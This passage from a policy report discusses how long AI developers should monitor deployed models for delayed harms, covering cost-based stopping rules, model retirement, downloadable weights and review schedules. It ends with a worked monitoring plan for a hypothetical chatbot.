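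The result also depends on whose losses are counted. If a developer would bear only a tenth of a $100 million harm, it would count the harm as $10 million and stop monitoring after 9 months, although 24 or 33 months would be better for society. This is a reason for regulators to set minimum monitoring periods even if developers are honest and calculate correctly.

Looking only one period ahead can be a mistake when harm takes time to prepare. Take the crime with four stages of preparation from the earlier example, with the same costs and $10 million of avoidable harm. The chance of detecting it in the first quarter is only 0.2%, which makes that quarter of monitoring worth about $19,000, so a monitor following the rule would never start. Over a full year the chance is 5.7%, which makes monitoring worth about $570,000, at a cost of $400,000. Monitors should therefore stop only if every longer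 period would also cost more than it is worth.

Rout, Kirkwood and colleagues, in *When to declare successful eradication of an invasive predator*, applied a similar rule to foxes that were killing penguins on Phillip Island in Australia. They estimated that 11 foxes remained in mid-2012 and asked how long managers should continue if they detected no more. Trapping, hunting and searching cost A$160,000 a year, and stopping too early would mean repeating six years of work, at A$960,000. The expected cost of declaring success after d years without a detection was

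(d − 1) × A$160,000 + (chance that foxes remain) × A$960,000

The expected cost was lowest after three years, at about A$620,000, even though there would still be a 31% chance that foxes remained. If a mistake cost 100 times the yearly budget rather than six times, it could be best to continue for nine years, when the chance of success would exceed 95%. The costs of AI harms vary at least as much, so a single monitoring period would be too long for some harms and too short for others.

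Rout and colleagues warn that their estimates may be optimistic because the foxes that survive are those that avoid traps and bait. Similarly, a developer that blocks careless misusers is left with those who know how to avoid its filters, so its chance of detecting misuse falls over time and a record with no detected misuse becomes less reassuring.

### When the model is replaced first

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.2, about five months later, on 9 November, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long software is supported. For a harm with exponentially distributed delays averaging six months, 57% of cases would have appeared by the successor's release if everyone had started using Fable 5 on the first day, but only 32% if people had started at an even rate over the five months.

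Developers usually keep an old model available after replacing it, but often not for long. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 60 days' notice that Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, less than 15 months after the date in the model's identifier. An earlier copy of the page shows that Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet exactly one year after the date in its identifier. An 18-month monitoring period would extend past the retirement date of either model.

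Monitors can respond by following something that lasts longer than one version.

| What monitors follow | Start of the clock | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model version | Its release | Sudden faults, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update | Ends before slow harms appear |
| A product line, such as all versions of a chatbot | Launch of the product | Misuse and accidents that recur across versions | Hard to tell which version was responsible |
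| A group of users | Each person's first use | Slow harms, including those that appear after someone leaves | Expensive, and people also use other companies' models |

Of these approaches, only following users measures latency as this report defines it. Someone who started with Fable 5 in June, switched to Fable 5.2 in November and shows signs of dependence the following March has nine months of exposure, whichever version contributed more. To compare versions, a developer could give the new one to a random half of its users a month before the rest. This would reveal fast effects of the change but not slow ones, because after that month both groups would be using the same model.

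#### After retirement

Retiring a model ends new exposure to it but not the harms already under way. Monitors can still survey former users, search any logs the company has kept and test whether the successor has the same flaw. They can no longer protect anyone by withdrawing the old model, but their findings can be used to warn and compensate people and to fix later models.

A company that keeps the old weights can also run the model again. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of models it retires, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, which also acknowledges that retirement limits research. If Nadia's accountant had complained two years later, the developer could have asked the old model the same tax question. But the accounting software's instructions and tools also affected the answer, so the weights alone might not reproduce it.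 The chat itself would be better evidence, and whether it still exists depends more on the retention period than on the monitoring period. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had finished an internal study of how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards.

#### Downloadable weights

A developer can't retire a model that people have downloaded, so there may be no last exposure from which to count the monitoring period. The developer can't restrict the model either, so detecting a harm prevents less of it, which weakens the case for monitoring under the cost-based rule. Monitoring can still be worth its cost, because banks, hospitals and software companies can defend themselves against a danger they know about.

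Exposure has to be estimated indirectly. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues counted the "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight popular open-source projects, and halved the weight of each star every two years as the software aged. Stars don't count users directly, but a rough estimate of growth is better than assuming that more incidents mean more risk. Developers can also build identifiable patterns into a model's outputs so that investigators can trace them. Ziosi and colleagues say this technique needs more research, partly because it can conflict with privacy. People who modify the model may also be able to remove the patterns.

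Any researcher can test the exact version of a downloadable model years later without the developer's permission, which is an advantage over retired hosted models.

### Regular reviews and checks tied to releases

Companies traditionally publish safety information when they release a model. This is convenient, but staff are under the most pressure just before a release, so they are likely to rush any task that could delay it. They may also have used the model internally for months by then. A more basic problem for delayed harms is that on release day the public has not yet used the new version, and evidence about the previous one is still arriving.

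Frequent releases make the timing worse. Endoflife.date lists six Claude models released on five dates between 1 September and 9 November 2026, with an average of about 17 days between dates. A review at each release would have had little new evidence about slow harms. A quarterly review could cover all the models in use, including those the company no longer promoted.

A fixed schedule has its own gap, because a dangerous model released the day after a quarterly review could be in use for three months before the next one. Checks at release are still necessary for harms that can appear within days, and an alarm should trigger a review at any time. Anthropic combines the two approaches by producing regular risk reports in addition to the assessments it publishes with each model, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports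 for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review of the reports.

### A plan for one model

Larch is a hypothetical hosted chatbot that can reset passwords for the service it belongs to and chats with people about their lives. It has 10 million users. Its developer will replace it after 5 months and retire it after 15. The plan below covers three harms. All of its numbers are assumed except the critical value, which comes from Kulldorff and Silva.

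| | Account takeover | Emotional dependence | Fewer entry-level jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Confirmed takeovers in a random sample of 100,000 accounts | Surveys of 4,000 new users, half of them with a daily limit on personal chats | Official and payroll data on hiring by age and occupation, plus the developer's usage figures |
| What monitors follow | The product line | The same people, including those who leave | AI models as a class |
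| Clock | Expected takeovers, at 2 a month without Larch | Months since each person's first use | Calendar time |
| Reviews | Weekly, with a final one after 11.5 months | After 6, 12 and 24 months | Yearly, with usage figures every quarter |
| Alarm | At least 4 takeovers and an LLR of 3.18 | Clearly worse results without the daily limit | A widening gap between exposed and other occupations |
| Grounds for stopping | 20 expected takeovers without an alarm | Differences within set limits at 12 and 24 months, and not growing | None tied to Larch |

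The sample should produce 20 takeovers in 10 months. The final review comes six weeks later because it may take that long for owners to report a takeover and investigators to confirm it. Meta took about that long to discover the attacks on Instagram. By Kulldorff and Silva's figures, this test has about a 94% chance of detecting a doubled risk but only about a 50% chance of detecting a risk that rises by half. The developer could raise that 50% chance to about 98% by monitoring the same sample for 50 months or a sample of 500,000 accounts for 10 months. The larger sample is better because most of the extra 40 months would come after Larch's retirement.

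If the alarm goes off, the developer requires a person to approve each password reset while staff investigate. If it doesn't, the developer ends the special checks but keeps its ordinary fraud team and a way for users to report problems. The count restarts if the assistant gains new powers over accounts or someone publishes an attack method.

The dependence study lasts longer than Larch, so most participants will move to its successor. The surveys continue, and the developer records which version each person used. At each review, monitors compare people with and without the daily limit. Both groups use Larch, so the comparison measures the effect of heavier personal use rather than the effect of using Larch at all. If 1,400 people in each group still answer, the margin of error for the difference in average well-being is about 0.09 standard deviations, after allowing for three reviews. The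 developer may stop only if the upper end of the range this margin gives is below 0.15 standard deviations. If heavier use has no effect, Larch has about a 94% chance of meeting this condition at any one review.

Because an average can hide a badly affected minority, the plan also limits the difference in the share of people who report lost sleep or missed work because of the chatbot. The upper end of the range for that difference must be below 3 percentage points. This is a weak guarantee, because a difference just under the limit would mean almost 300,000 people harmed among 10 million users. Lowering the limit to 1 point would require about nine times as many participants. The developer could instead study the groups it expects to be most vulnerable. Between surveys, it can watch for early signs that Williams and Scurrell suggest measuring, such as longer sessions, more frequent returns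 and difficulty ending a conversation. A successor that behaves much more warmly than Larch requires a new group of participants.

The plan gives the developer no way to show that Larch hasn't reduced entry-level jobs. With a monthly drift of 0.1% and the complications described earlier, economists would need about 47 months to detect the effect, more than three times as long as Larch is available. The developer has to publish quarterly data on how people in each occupation and region use its models, and keep the same format each time a model is replaced. It can stop when its models' share of AI use at work falls to 1%, which the plan treats as negligible.

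The developer files the plan with an outside auditor before release. Otherwise, the developer could choose a lower T or a looser limit on dependence after seeing the first results.
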